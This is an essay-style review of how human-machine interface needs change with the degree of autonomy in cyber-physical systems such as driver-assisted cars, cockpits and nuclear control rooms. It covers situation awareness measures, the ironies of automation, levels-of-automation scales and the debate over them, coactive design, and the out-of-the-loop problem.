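# Human-machine interface requirements at different degrees of autonomy in cyber-physical systems

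## The operator, the interface and situation awareness

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked software senses and controls. Examples include cars with driver assistance, airliners on autopilot, drone fleets and power stations. Most still have an operator, a person who controls the machine, supervises it, backs it up or assists it from a distance. The human-machine interface (HMI) is everything the operator and the machine use to exchange information and commands, including forces in a steering wheel and warning sounds as well as screens and buttons. What the operator needs from the interface depends on how much of the work the software does. A driver who is steering needs to feel the road through the wheel, but once software takes over the steering, the driver needs to know whether it is still tracking the lane and will continue to do so past the next roadworks. Researchers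 in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this shift since the 1970s, first in cockpits and control rooms and later in cars.

### A car on the motorway

When a car travels at 110 km/h with its speed-keeping and lane-keeping software on, sensors (cameras and radar) measure the lane markings and the gap to the vehicle ahead. A computer, the controller, compares those measurements with targets (the set speed, the middle of the lane) and calculates a correction. Actuators then turn the steering, press the brakes or change the engine's output. The sensors measure the resulting motion of the car, which is the physical process, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this a closed loop because each correction affects the next measurement.

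The driver connects to this loop through the interface, receiving information through dashboard symbols, chimes and vibrations and giving commands through the pedals, buttons and wheel. The driver can also look through the windscreen, which gives a check on the machine that does not depend on its sensors. An operator in a control room, or one driving a car remotely, sees only what the interface shows.

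In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) describe driving as three nested loops that run at the same time. In the innermost, the driver steers and adjusts speed over milliseconds to seconds. In the middle one, the driver responds to events and plans manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes. The outermost is navigation, over minutes to hours. Merat and colleagues stress that the loops depend on each other, so lane-keeping software that takes over the innermost one also affects the other two. Where the car sits in its lane affects which hazards it meets, and a driver who no longer steers loses the small cues that steering provided.

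Physical processes are harder to oversee than office software because they keep moving while the operator thinks. Someone who finds a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can stop, work out what happened and undo it. The motorway car covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who takes five seconds to interpret a warning has travelled 150 metres, and a collision can't be undone. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, sorted processes by how quickly a failure needs a response. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. Manual shutdown is workable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic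 response whatever it cost, and thought that without one the plant should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The motorway car falls between these cases because it can stop, but a stationary car in a live lane is also a hazard.

### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do, and autonomy is the degree to which the machine does that work without a person. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the UK government's 2023 white paper on AI, which applies the word "autonomy" to systems that can make decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". A car can therefore be heavily automated and barely autonomous. For example, software may steer, accelerate and brake while the driver still does all the monitoring and must watch the road every second. It therefore makes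 more sense to judge autonomy function by function than to give the whole car a single grade, although engineers have built several scales that grade whole systems.

Much of the vocabulary for the operator's role goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on undersea manipulators in the 1970s. In direct control, a person's commands drive the actuators continuously. The person may be in the machine or far from it, so remote driving with a wheel and pedals counts as direct control. In supervisory control, a computer closes the loop by itself, at least for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when necessary. For example, a motorway driver may set a speed and a following distance, monitor the software, and brake when it misses a merging lorry.

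Supervising is therefore a different job from driving. It involves planning and diagnosis as well as watching, and it includes long periods that require no action.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe an operator as being in or out of the loop. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a 1972 patent from Goodyear Aerospace, which described leaving the controller "out of the loop" while a computer directed aircraft. The phrase then spread without an agreed definition. Some writers on driving used it for drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel, others for drivers who had stopped paying attention to the road. When Merat and colleagues' working group, drawn from universities, research institutes and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan, met to agree on a definition, its own human-factors specialists held fundamentally different ideas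 of what "the loop" was.

Merat and colleagues define the driver's state by physical control and monitoring. A driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop. One who watches while the software steers is on the loop. A driver who has stopped monitoring the situation is out of the loop. An earlier working group, which advised the UN body that harmonises vehicle rules, had defined an out-of-the-loop driver as "not immediately aware of the vehicle and the road traffic situation" because the driver is not monitoring, deciding or providing input. Merat and colleagues objected that this definition did not define its key words and ignored the several levels of the driving task. They also wanted to keep the state separate from its consequences. The slower or worse intervention that tends to follow is the out-of-the-loop problem, which experimenters have to demonstrate because the definition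 does not imply it.

Wilson and colleagues criticise the vocabulary for a different reason. They argue that "human in the loop" blurs two meanings. Someone kept in the loop in the everyday sense receives information and does not usually expect to act on it, but a person in a control loop changes what the machine does. A supplier can therefore use the term to imply that a person is in control when that person is only informed. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They direct their criticism at software that makes or supports decisions, where they see no return path that would form a loop. They accept the term for machines with sensors, a controller and actuators, and reproduce Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control as a real example.

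A car thus escapes the main charge, but I think not all of it would be lost on a car designer.

"On the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to. The term does not specify whether the person would have the time or the controls to do so, and it covers a driver with two seconds to react as well as one with twenty. A usable interface requirement must specify what the operator can see and change, and how quickly.

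### Situation awareness

Monitoring is only useful if it gives the operator an accurate picture. The standard term for that picture is situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley's standard 1995 definition describes it as perceiving the elements of an environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future (quoted in Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*).

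On the motorway, perception (level 1) means noticing that a lorry in the next lane is indicating and that a green symbol on the dashboard has turned grey. Comprehension (level 2) means understanding that the lorry is about to pull out and that grey means lane-keeping has switched off. Projection (level 3) means expecting that within a few seconds the lorry will fill the gap ahead, and that the car will drift unless the driver steers. A driver can fail at any level. Many people would see the symbol change colour without knowing what it meant, and a brighter symbol would not help them. Once software does part of the driving, the "situation" also includes the software.

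Some critics dispute the concept of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, reports that one critic called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and interfaces, and that it is a mistake to look for it in one person's mind. The dispute matters in accident investigations, because saying that the operator "lost situation awareness" relabels the failure and attributes it to a person without explaining why the available cues did not work.

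### How researchers measure it

Moens and colleagues counted 38 measurement tools. Three of them account for much of the evidence on interfaces.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised, interrupts a task to question the operator about it. In a driving study, for example, the simulator freezes at an unpredictable moment, the screens go blank, and the driver answers questions about which lane the lorry is in, whether lane-keeping is on, and which vehicle they will reach first. Researchers score the answers against what was happening in the simulation. The recommended procedure calls for at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart and no longer than two minutes each, with about 10 to 15 questions per freeze. SAGAT has the best record of the three. It detected a difference that theory predicted in 85.5% of 152 studies, and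 in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. Moens and colleagues raise a concern about independence because these figures come from Endsley's own reviews, though the underlying studies come from many different research groups.

SAGAT requires freezing the scenario, which is impossible on a real motorway. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* also raises this difficulty for tests in road traffic. The questions may prompt people to recall or look for things they would otherwise have ignored, and they cover only what the experimenter thought to ask about.

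The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. Researchers ask the operator one question at a time and record the response time and whether the answer is right. The premise is that an operator with a good grasp of the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look. But operators may put off a question until they are ready, so SPAM can miss the busy moments that matter most, and its scores correlate with workload. Its sensitivity was 64%. It is also not clearly less disruptive than SAGAT, which freezes the task. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found such an effect for SAGAT.

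The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) simply asks people afterwards. The experimenters in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used the ten-item version, with each item on a ten-point scale. Three items concern the demands of the situation, four the attention the person had available (supply), and three the person's understanding. The usual overall score is:

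SA = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

Automation that makes driving feel easy can raise a supervising driver's SART score without giving the driver any information. A relaxed driver who gives 5 to each understanding item, 2 to each demand item and 6 to each supply item scores 15 − (6 − 24) = 33. A busy driver who gives 9 to each understanding item, 8 to each demand item and the same 6 to each supply item scores 27 − (24 − 24) = 27. The relaxed driver scores higher despite reporting far less understanding.

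A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people do not know what they have failed to notice. Most studies in the review by Moens and colleagues found no significant correlation between SART and the question-based methods, and SART scores tracked workload and confidence instead. People who did well also tend to rate their awareness generously. Eye tracking avoids self-report and works on real roads, but it mostly captures level 1 because it records where the driver looked, not what the driver understood.

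A good awareness score is weak evidence that an operator will perform well. Endsley's synthesis of the research gave an average correlation of about 0.46 between awareness and performance, but it averaged only the results that reached or approached statistical significance. Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers and found a correlation of 0.29, which accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive link. A designer who shows that a new display improves awareness has reason to expect operators to intervene better, but still has to test whether they do.

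### The ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the problem that most later work on supervisory interfaces tries to solve. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation. The operator is then left with "an arbitrary collection" of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and the designers give little thought to supporting those tasks.

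The operator also gets worse at those tasks. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. An experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting, whereas an unpractised one overshoots and oscillates around it. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Someone who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

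Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research on vigilance from 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator must also check a computer that the owners installed because it controls the process better than a person. When the computer weighs more factors, and weighs them faster, than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need intervention, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

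Bainbridge's argument draws on industrial experience and other people's studies rather than an experiment, and it concerns trained staff in process plants. Some of it applies even more strongly to motorway driving. Plant operators can practise on simulators and work beside experienced colleagues, but most drivers do neither. Driving software is also most likely to disengage in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, where driving is hard for anyone. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. People who learn to drive in cars that do most of the steering could lack manual driving skills in the same way.

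Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, reviewed accidents since 1983 and concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised remained open. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to the discipline itself, arguing that its standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also enlarge the problem they are meant to reduce. Bainbridge had already reported a case of this, a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

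## Degrees of autonomy and the operator's role at each

The computer aid in Bainbridge's 1980 example gave advice and left the decision to the operators. Other machines act once a person approves, or act first and report afterwards. Since the 1970s engineers have tried to rank these arrangements on scales, partly to describe what each one leaves for the operator to do. The scales measure different things, so the same system can rank high on one and low on another.

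### Ten levels of deciding

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, describes ten levels of autonomy according to who chooses an action and what the computer tells the operator about it. This summary follows the usual later wording, which differs slightly from the original. At level 1 the operator does everything. The computer lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only when its program selects the event for reporting at level 9. At level 10 it acts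 and ignores the operator.

Moving up one level on this scale can greatly change what the interface must provide. Suppose a car on the motorway proposes to overtake a slow lorry while the driver is looking at a road sign. At level 5 the car stays in its lane because the driver has not approved, but at level 6 it changes lane because the driver has not objected. A quiet message is therefore enough at level 5, while level 6 requires an alert strong enough to get a busy driver's attention, a visible countdown and a veto control within reach.

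The ten levels indicate little about where the computer got its information. A computer at level 4 may have sensed and analysed the whole situation by itself, or the operator may have typed in all the data.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

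Take a motorway car that keeps its lane and its gap to the vehicle ahead, proposes lane changes for the driver to approve, and warns of a possible collision. Classified function by function, it looks like this:

| Stage | Keeping lane and gap | Changing lane | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: cameras and radar measure the lane and the gap | Medium: radar covers the next lane, and the driver checks the mirrors | High: radar measures distance and closing speed |
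| Analysing it | High: software calculates the error from the target | High: software estimates whether the space is long enough | High: software estimates the time to impact |
| Choosing an action | High, within the speed and gap the driver has set | Medium: the car proposes and the driver approves | Low: the driver chooses whether to brake or steer |
| Carrying it out | High: the car steers and brakes | High: the car steers after approval | Low: the driver acts |

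The interface matters most where work passes between machine and person. The collision warning system analyzes the situation and leaves the response to the driver, so it has to convey the danger and its rough location in a fraction of a second, but need not give reasons. For a lane change, the car proposes the move, the driver decides, and the car carries it out. The display therefore has to show the proposal and the space it depends on, and let the driver accept or reject it. Lane-keeping passes no part of the task to the driver in normal operation, but its display has to keep showing what the sensors have found so that the driver can compare it with the road.

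Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model as a design procedure. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, reliance on the machine and manual skill. The designer then adjusts the level to account for the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. The procedure depends on predicting how people will perform at each level, and much of the later dispute is about whether this is possible.

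### Five levels in a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers use a scale with a different emphasis. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff review control-room designs. They adapted five levels from the work of Charles Billings, an aviation researcher:

1. In manual operation, operators perform every task.
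2. In shared operation, the automation performs some parts of a task and operators perform the rest.
3. In operation by consent, the automation acts when operators direct it to. They monitor closely and approve its actions.
4. In operation by exception, the automation does everything unless it meets specified circumstances, in which case operators must approve the critical decisions.
5. In autonomous operation, the automation performs all tasks, while operators monitor it and act as a backup "if necessary, feasible, and permitted".

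The top level therefore still includes a person who monitors the system. On a driving scale, "level 5" means that the vehicle needs no driver, so a designer who applied that meaning to a reactor would leave out the displays that its operator depends on.

The level of autonomy can also change within one task. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised procedure that normally runs a set sequence of steps and then stops for the operator, which is operation by consent. Operators may sometimes want to control each step themselves, which moves the same software down to shared operation.

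Their list of functions resembles the four stages but adds interface management, the automation of the displays themselves. For example, software may select the screen that suits the current state of the plant. This selection determines which evidence the operator sees first, and an operator who doesn't know that software picked the screen may not look for other screens.

### Six levels of driving automation

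The best-known scale for cars is J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International first published in 2014. It sorts driving features by who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who responds when the feature reaches its limits.

At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both, but at either level the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the feature does the whole driving task under the conditions it was designed for, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver becomes a fallback user, who need not supervise but must take over when the feature issues a takeover request. A level 4 feature also works only under set conditions, but when it can't continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human help.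 This is a stable state, usually a safe stop. A level 5 feature does the same wherever a human driver could drive.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the 2016 edition of J3016 excludes from its classification automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance that intervenes only briefly, even though both act on the car's speed or path. A level 0 car can therefore brake hard without a command from its driver, who needs to know that this can happen.

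Specialists also misread the boundary between levels 2 and 3. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) adapts the driving levels to warships and describes level 3 as automation in control "but driver monitoring required". Under J3016, the driver must monitor at level 2 but not at level 3. The two readings lead to different interfaces. A driver who must monitor needs a continuous picture of what the car has detected, and the car needs to check that the driver is looking. If the driver is allowed to read a book instead, the interface needs an alert that will get their attention while they are reading.

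### What each role requires

For interface design, it is more useful to sort systems by the operator's role. Direct control and constant supervision cover most of driving automation levels 0 to 2, and standby corresponds to level 3. Vehicles at level 4 often have remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or approval while the vehicle continues to control itself. For instance, a remote assistant might confirm that a driverless car may cross a solid line to pass a parked van.

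| Role | What the person must know | How soon they must act | Controls they need | What the machine must detect about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The vehicle's motion and surroundings from moment to moment | Continuously, within a second or so | Steering, brakes and power | Their commands, and ideally signs of drowsiness |
| Assistance under constant supervision | The same, plus which functions are on, what the sensors have found and which limits are near | At once, often with no warning | Full driving controls that override the software when used normally | Whether they are watching the road and able to intervene |
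| Standby for takeover | That the machine has control and when that should end; at a takeover request, the reason and the traffic situation | Within seconds of the request | Full driving controls, plus a clear way to accept control | Whether they are in the seat, awake and fit to respond, and whether they have really taken over |
| Remote assistance | What decision the machine needs, the scene around it and how old the images are | Within seconds to minutes, while the machine waits in a safe state | Approve, refuse, suggest a route or order a stop | Whether a qualified person is connected and dealing with this request |
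| No operator | As a passenger: the destination, any fault and how to get help | No duty to act | Destination, stop request and emergency call | Whether anyone is aboard, belted in or in difficulty |

In *Engineering Human-in-the-Loop Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gil, Albert and colleagues (2020) argue that designers should specify a model of the person along with the task. They include attention, fatigue and stress in the model, and borrow a scheme that separates opportunity, willingness and capability. A fallback user can lack any one of these three without lacking the others. Someone who has climbed into the back seat has no opportunity to take over, someone absorbed in a film may be unwilling to stop watching, and someone asleep is incapable of taking over. A seat sensor would detect only the first problem.

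Gil and colleagues also make prompts more obtrusive for tasks that demand more attention. A driver who has two seconds to brake should get a different alert from a remote assistant with a queue of requests.

### Why standby is harder than supervision

Greater autonomy may well reduce the operator's total effort, since a fallback user can spend an hour doing nothing. But the hardest moment of the job gets harder when the operator moves from supervision to standby, and gets easier again only once the machine no longer needs a person to take over.

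Supervising is a poor job for a driver, but one who is paying attention has a fairly current understanding of the traffic. If a lorry cuts in, the driver has seen it coming and can brake within a second or two. A fallback user may not have looked at the road for twenty minutes, so the machine allows a time budget, the period between the takeover request and the moment by which the person must be in control. Even ten seconds can be tight. While the motorway car covers about 300 metres, the fallback user has to put down whatever they were holding, find the lorry, work out what the machine could not handle, and get hands and feet into position. A remote assistant may start with no knowledge of the situation, but this matters less because the vehicle can wait.

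The operator's difficulty depends on how long they need to understand the situation compared with how long the machine can stay safe without help. An operator on standby may need more time to understand the situation, but the machine can't necessarily stay safe for longer.

Frizell and Weir, like Bainbridge, advise against short-notice takeover in any long drive, largely because the driver has no time to catch up and conditions are likely to be difficult. They accept a monitoring role for short tasks such as parking, where a driver can stay engaged, and otherwise recommend going straight from level 2 to level 4. Their argument is based on professional judgement, not an experiment. They also wrongly describe level 3 as requiring the driver to monitor, but a driver without that duty would have even more to catch up on.

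Frizell and Weir show how much the operator's role at a given level depends on the setting. A level 4 car usually reaches its limits at a place it can predict, such as the end of an approved stretch of motorway. It can warn the driver well ahead, and pull over if the driver isn't ready. A warship's automation may hand over because a missile has damaged the ship. The operator then has no warning, may be overseeing the automation as a secondary duty, and has to work out where help is needed before helping. Frizell and Weir therefore regard levels 3 and 4 as potentially dangerous on a warship, and advise designers to avoid both if possible.

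Staff cuts can also create an unplanned standby role. In one of Frizell and Weir's examples, a team leader directs several operators who each work with automation at level 2 or below. The designers then automate two of the jobs completely and assign one person to watch both. That person has to step in when either piece of software fails, perhaps while dealing with the other, even though each may look fully autonomous on its own.

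Endsley's 2017 paper *From Here to Autonomy*, which presents a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, restates much of Bainbridge's argument as an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves operators less aware and less able to take over. Improving the software without changing the interface may therefore make operators perform worse on the rare occasions when they must take over.

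### The dispute over levels

Some of the strongest criticism of levels of autonomy came from organisations that had tried to build systems with them. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the US Defense Science Board reviewed military studies of the levels and called them "counter-productive". The armed services were spending time and money on competing definitions, and were turning Sheridan's levels into development plans, with each level as the next machine to build.

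The task force had several objections to levels of autonomy. Levels direct attention to the computer, although the result depends on the computer and its operator together. They also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when many functions run at once, each with its own division of labour. A drone may hold its altitude without help while one crew member points the camera and another approves a new route. Programmers who aim for the next level also tend to neglect the displays that would let operators confirm that the machine is following the mission's priorities, so extra staff have to compensate.

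The task force proposed that designers instead look at a system in three ways. First, they would identify who uses each function, from the person flying the vehicle to the mission commander. Second, they would follow the mission through time, because launch, cruise and landing may need different divisions of labour. Third, they would examine trade-offs that autonomy can upset. For instance, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may be brittle in unexpected ones, and a system that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to abandon a bad one.

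The task force based this on briefings and its members' experience, and did not compare projects that used levels of autonomy with those that did not. It also reported that the services had rushed drones into war zones with little time for training or refinement. That haste would explain some of the poor interfaces, whatever scale the engineers had used.

Sheridan has largely sided with the critics on this point. As Canellas and Haga (2020) report, he wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road-safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

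The academic debate over the scales peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop one of the scales, opened the issue by questioning the assumptions behind them. Experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, and models of human information processing might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Kaber proposed improving the scales. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, uses SAE's driving levels as an example. He would add to each level a description of how it affects driver performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

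Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years it was time to consider dropping the concept of levels of automation. They mainly disputed the claim that a system's level predicts how its operators will perform. The leading meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, but only four included participants other than students, and one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators. As automation increased, routine performance fell in one study, rose in another and showed no reliable change in the other three.

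That is a good reason not to apply laboratory results to a control room, but it is weaker evidence that levels have no effect there. The scoring method counted only statistically significant differences. Professional operators are hard to recruit, so studies of them may be small, and small studies often miss real differences.

The practical examples in the same paper are harder to dismiss. Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in a hierarchy. After using them, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. They rewrote the policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did.

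In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley defended levels of autonomy as one part of a larger model, in which designers choose the level for each function and when the automation should operate. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise argued that changes to the stages-and-levels model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had explored intermediate levels as an alternative to giving a whole task to either the person or the machine, hoping to keep the operator involved.

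Endsley and the Defense Science Board disagree less than their language suggests. Endsley does not propose a single number for a whole vehicle, and the Board mostly objects to people who did. A level is a reasonable shorthand for how one function works at one moment, but it is a poor specification for the same reason that "on the loop" is. Researchers still dispute whether levels predict human performance in realistic work, and so far there is too little evidence from professional operators to settle the question.

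Classifying systems by level also does not address some interface questions. While designing for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should handle that exchange privately or the whole crew should hear it. They found nothing in the research on levels to help with either decision.

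### Coactive design

Coactive design, developed by Matthew Johnson and colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and elsewhere, focuses on where the person and the machine depend on each other rather than on how much the machine does alone. Some of this dependence is unavoidable because neither can do the job alone, and some is optional because one could help the other do it faster or more reliably.

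The method begins by breaking a task into small steps and listing what each step requires. For every step, the designer rates whether the machine can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it. The designer then rates whether a person could make the step more efficient or more reliable, must help, or cannot help. The ratings are repeated with the person as the main performer and the machine in support. Wherever one can help the other, the interface has to provide three things:

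- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of what the other has found out.
- Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

When a lorry is about to merge in front of the motorway car, the car measures the lorry's distance better than the driver can, but it may be worse at recognising that the lorry is about to pull out. The driver can see that the lorry's lane is ending and that it has started to drift, and could therefore make this recognition more reliable. To do so, the driver needs to see whether the car has detected the lorry (observability) and know whether the car will slow down or hold its speed (predictability). The driver also needs a way to make the car leave more room without switching the whole system off (directability).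 Designers could not have derived this last requirement from a level 2 label, and many would offer only the brake pedal.

The car also depends on the driver. If it relies on the driver to notice merging lorries, it has to detect whether the driver is looking ahead and be able to redirect the driver's attention.

Johnson and colleagues tested the approach in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US defence research competition in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a restricted communications link. Their team came first. One win does not show how much of the result was due to the design method and how much to the skill of the programmers and operators, but it does show that engineers can use the method to build a complicated system under a deadline.

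A table of dependencies takes more analysis than assigning a level, which a designer can do in an afternoon. The designer has to estimate what the machine and the person can each do at every step, and those estimates change with each software update. Kaber places the method in detailed design and later stages, when engineers have prototypes and can watch people use them.

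## How automation changes attention and situation awareness

Coactive design requires an estimate of how well the person can help at each step, which depends partly on what the person has just been doing. A driver who has spent an hour watching software steer may lack the feel for the road surface and the current knowledge of the traffic that a driver who had been steering would have. The driver may then intervene more slowly or less effectively, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. It has several causes, and a better display removes only some of them.

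### How watching leads to poor intervention

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, attribute the problem to a loss of manual skill and situation awareness. They trace the loss of awareness to poor vigilance and complacency (relying on the machine without checking it), a shift from active to passive information processing, and changes in the feedback the operator receives.

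Vigilance can fail within a single drive. Suppose the motorway car has held its lane for forty minutes. The driver has checked the road and the dashboard hundreds of times and found nothing wrong, so the driver checks less often or looks at the display without taking it in. Bainbridge put the limit for effective watching at about half an hour, but researchers still dispute why performance declines. In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al.*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected that a paper discussing the decline in terms of observers' "task engagement" neglected mental workload, what observers expect to see, and individual differences. The designer's remedy depends on the cause. If watching uses up a limited capacity for attention, shorter spells and breaks should help. If people stop expecting faults, they may need to encounter some,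 for instance in practice drills.

Even a driver who keeps watching the road can process what they see passively. A driver who is steering predicts how the car will respond to each movement of the wheel, so if it slides further than expected, they learn that the road is slippery. A driver watching the software steer has no such prediction to compare with the result. Psychologists have found something similar in memory experiments, called the generation effect, where people remember material better if they produced it themselves.

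Some information never reaches the supervising driver. In a crosswind, a driver who is steering feels the wheel pull and holds it slightly to one side. Lane-keeping software makes the same correction, and the driver may notice nothing. If the software then switches off, the correction disappears and the car swerves. An autopilot can similarly hide a slowly developing fault by compensating for it until the autopilot reaches the limit of its range.

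Skill fades over months and years, and rest does not restore it. Many airline pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes of each flight, which makes them a good group to test. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

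Bainbridge had worried most about the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. These pilots had largely kept that judgement, but had more difficulty with the mental work that the automation normally did for them. The experiment didn't measure the pilots' skills before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

When the software fails, the driver notices the drift late, needs extra time to work out what is happening, and may then correct too hard because they have no feel for the grip.

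### What a display can repair

| What degrades | What the interface can do | What needs training or a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Make a detected change hard to miss | Staying alert for faults that the machine has not detected: shorter watches, or a more active job |
| Active processing | Show what the machine is about to do, so that the operator can compare it with what happens | Giving the operator a reason to make the comparison: real decisions within the task |
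| Feedback | Restore it, for example by showing how hard the software is steering or passing that force through the wheel | Learning what the restored signal means |
| Skill | Guide a correction, or allow more time for it | Regular practice, by hand and without the usual aids |

Lost feedback is the problem an interface can fix most directly, because the machine already has the missing information. For example, software that is holding a car against a crosswind can report how much steering it is applying and how much more it can apply. Poor vigilance is harder to fix, because a display can highlight only what the sensors detect, and the driver is there partly to catch what they miss.

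Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. He includes cases in which the automation "performs as designed" and an unsafe event still follows. His argument seems right but incomplete, because a pilot also has to know what a displayed state implies. Barshi (2024), writing in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, gives the example of "altitude capture", the state in which an autopilot changes from climbing to level flight at the assigned height. Airlines put great effort into teaching pilots such states and the order in which they occur. The display can show the words "altitude capture", but pilots know only from training what the aircraft should do next, and therefore when it is doing something else.

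Changing the task is a more drastic remedy than improving the display. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a flying experiment in which a computer located and identified targets. The pilot made the final decision to release a weapon under partial automation, but the computer made it under full automation. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation, although they had more to do. Making one real decision seems to have kept them more alert than only watching did, and a better display might not have had the same effect.

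### When a decision aid fails

Endsley and Kiris tested how people perform when a machine they have relied on for advice fails. Students made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The experimenters varied how much control the students kept over the decisions, then made the system fail so that the students had to decide alone. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness the students lost depended strongly on their level of control.

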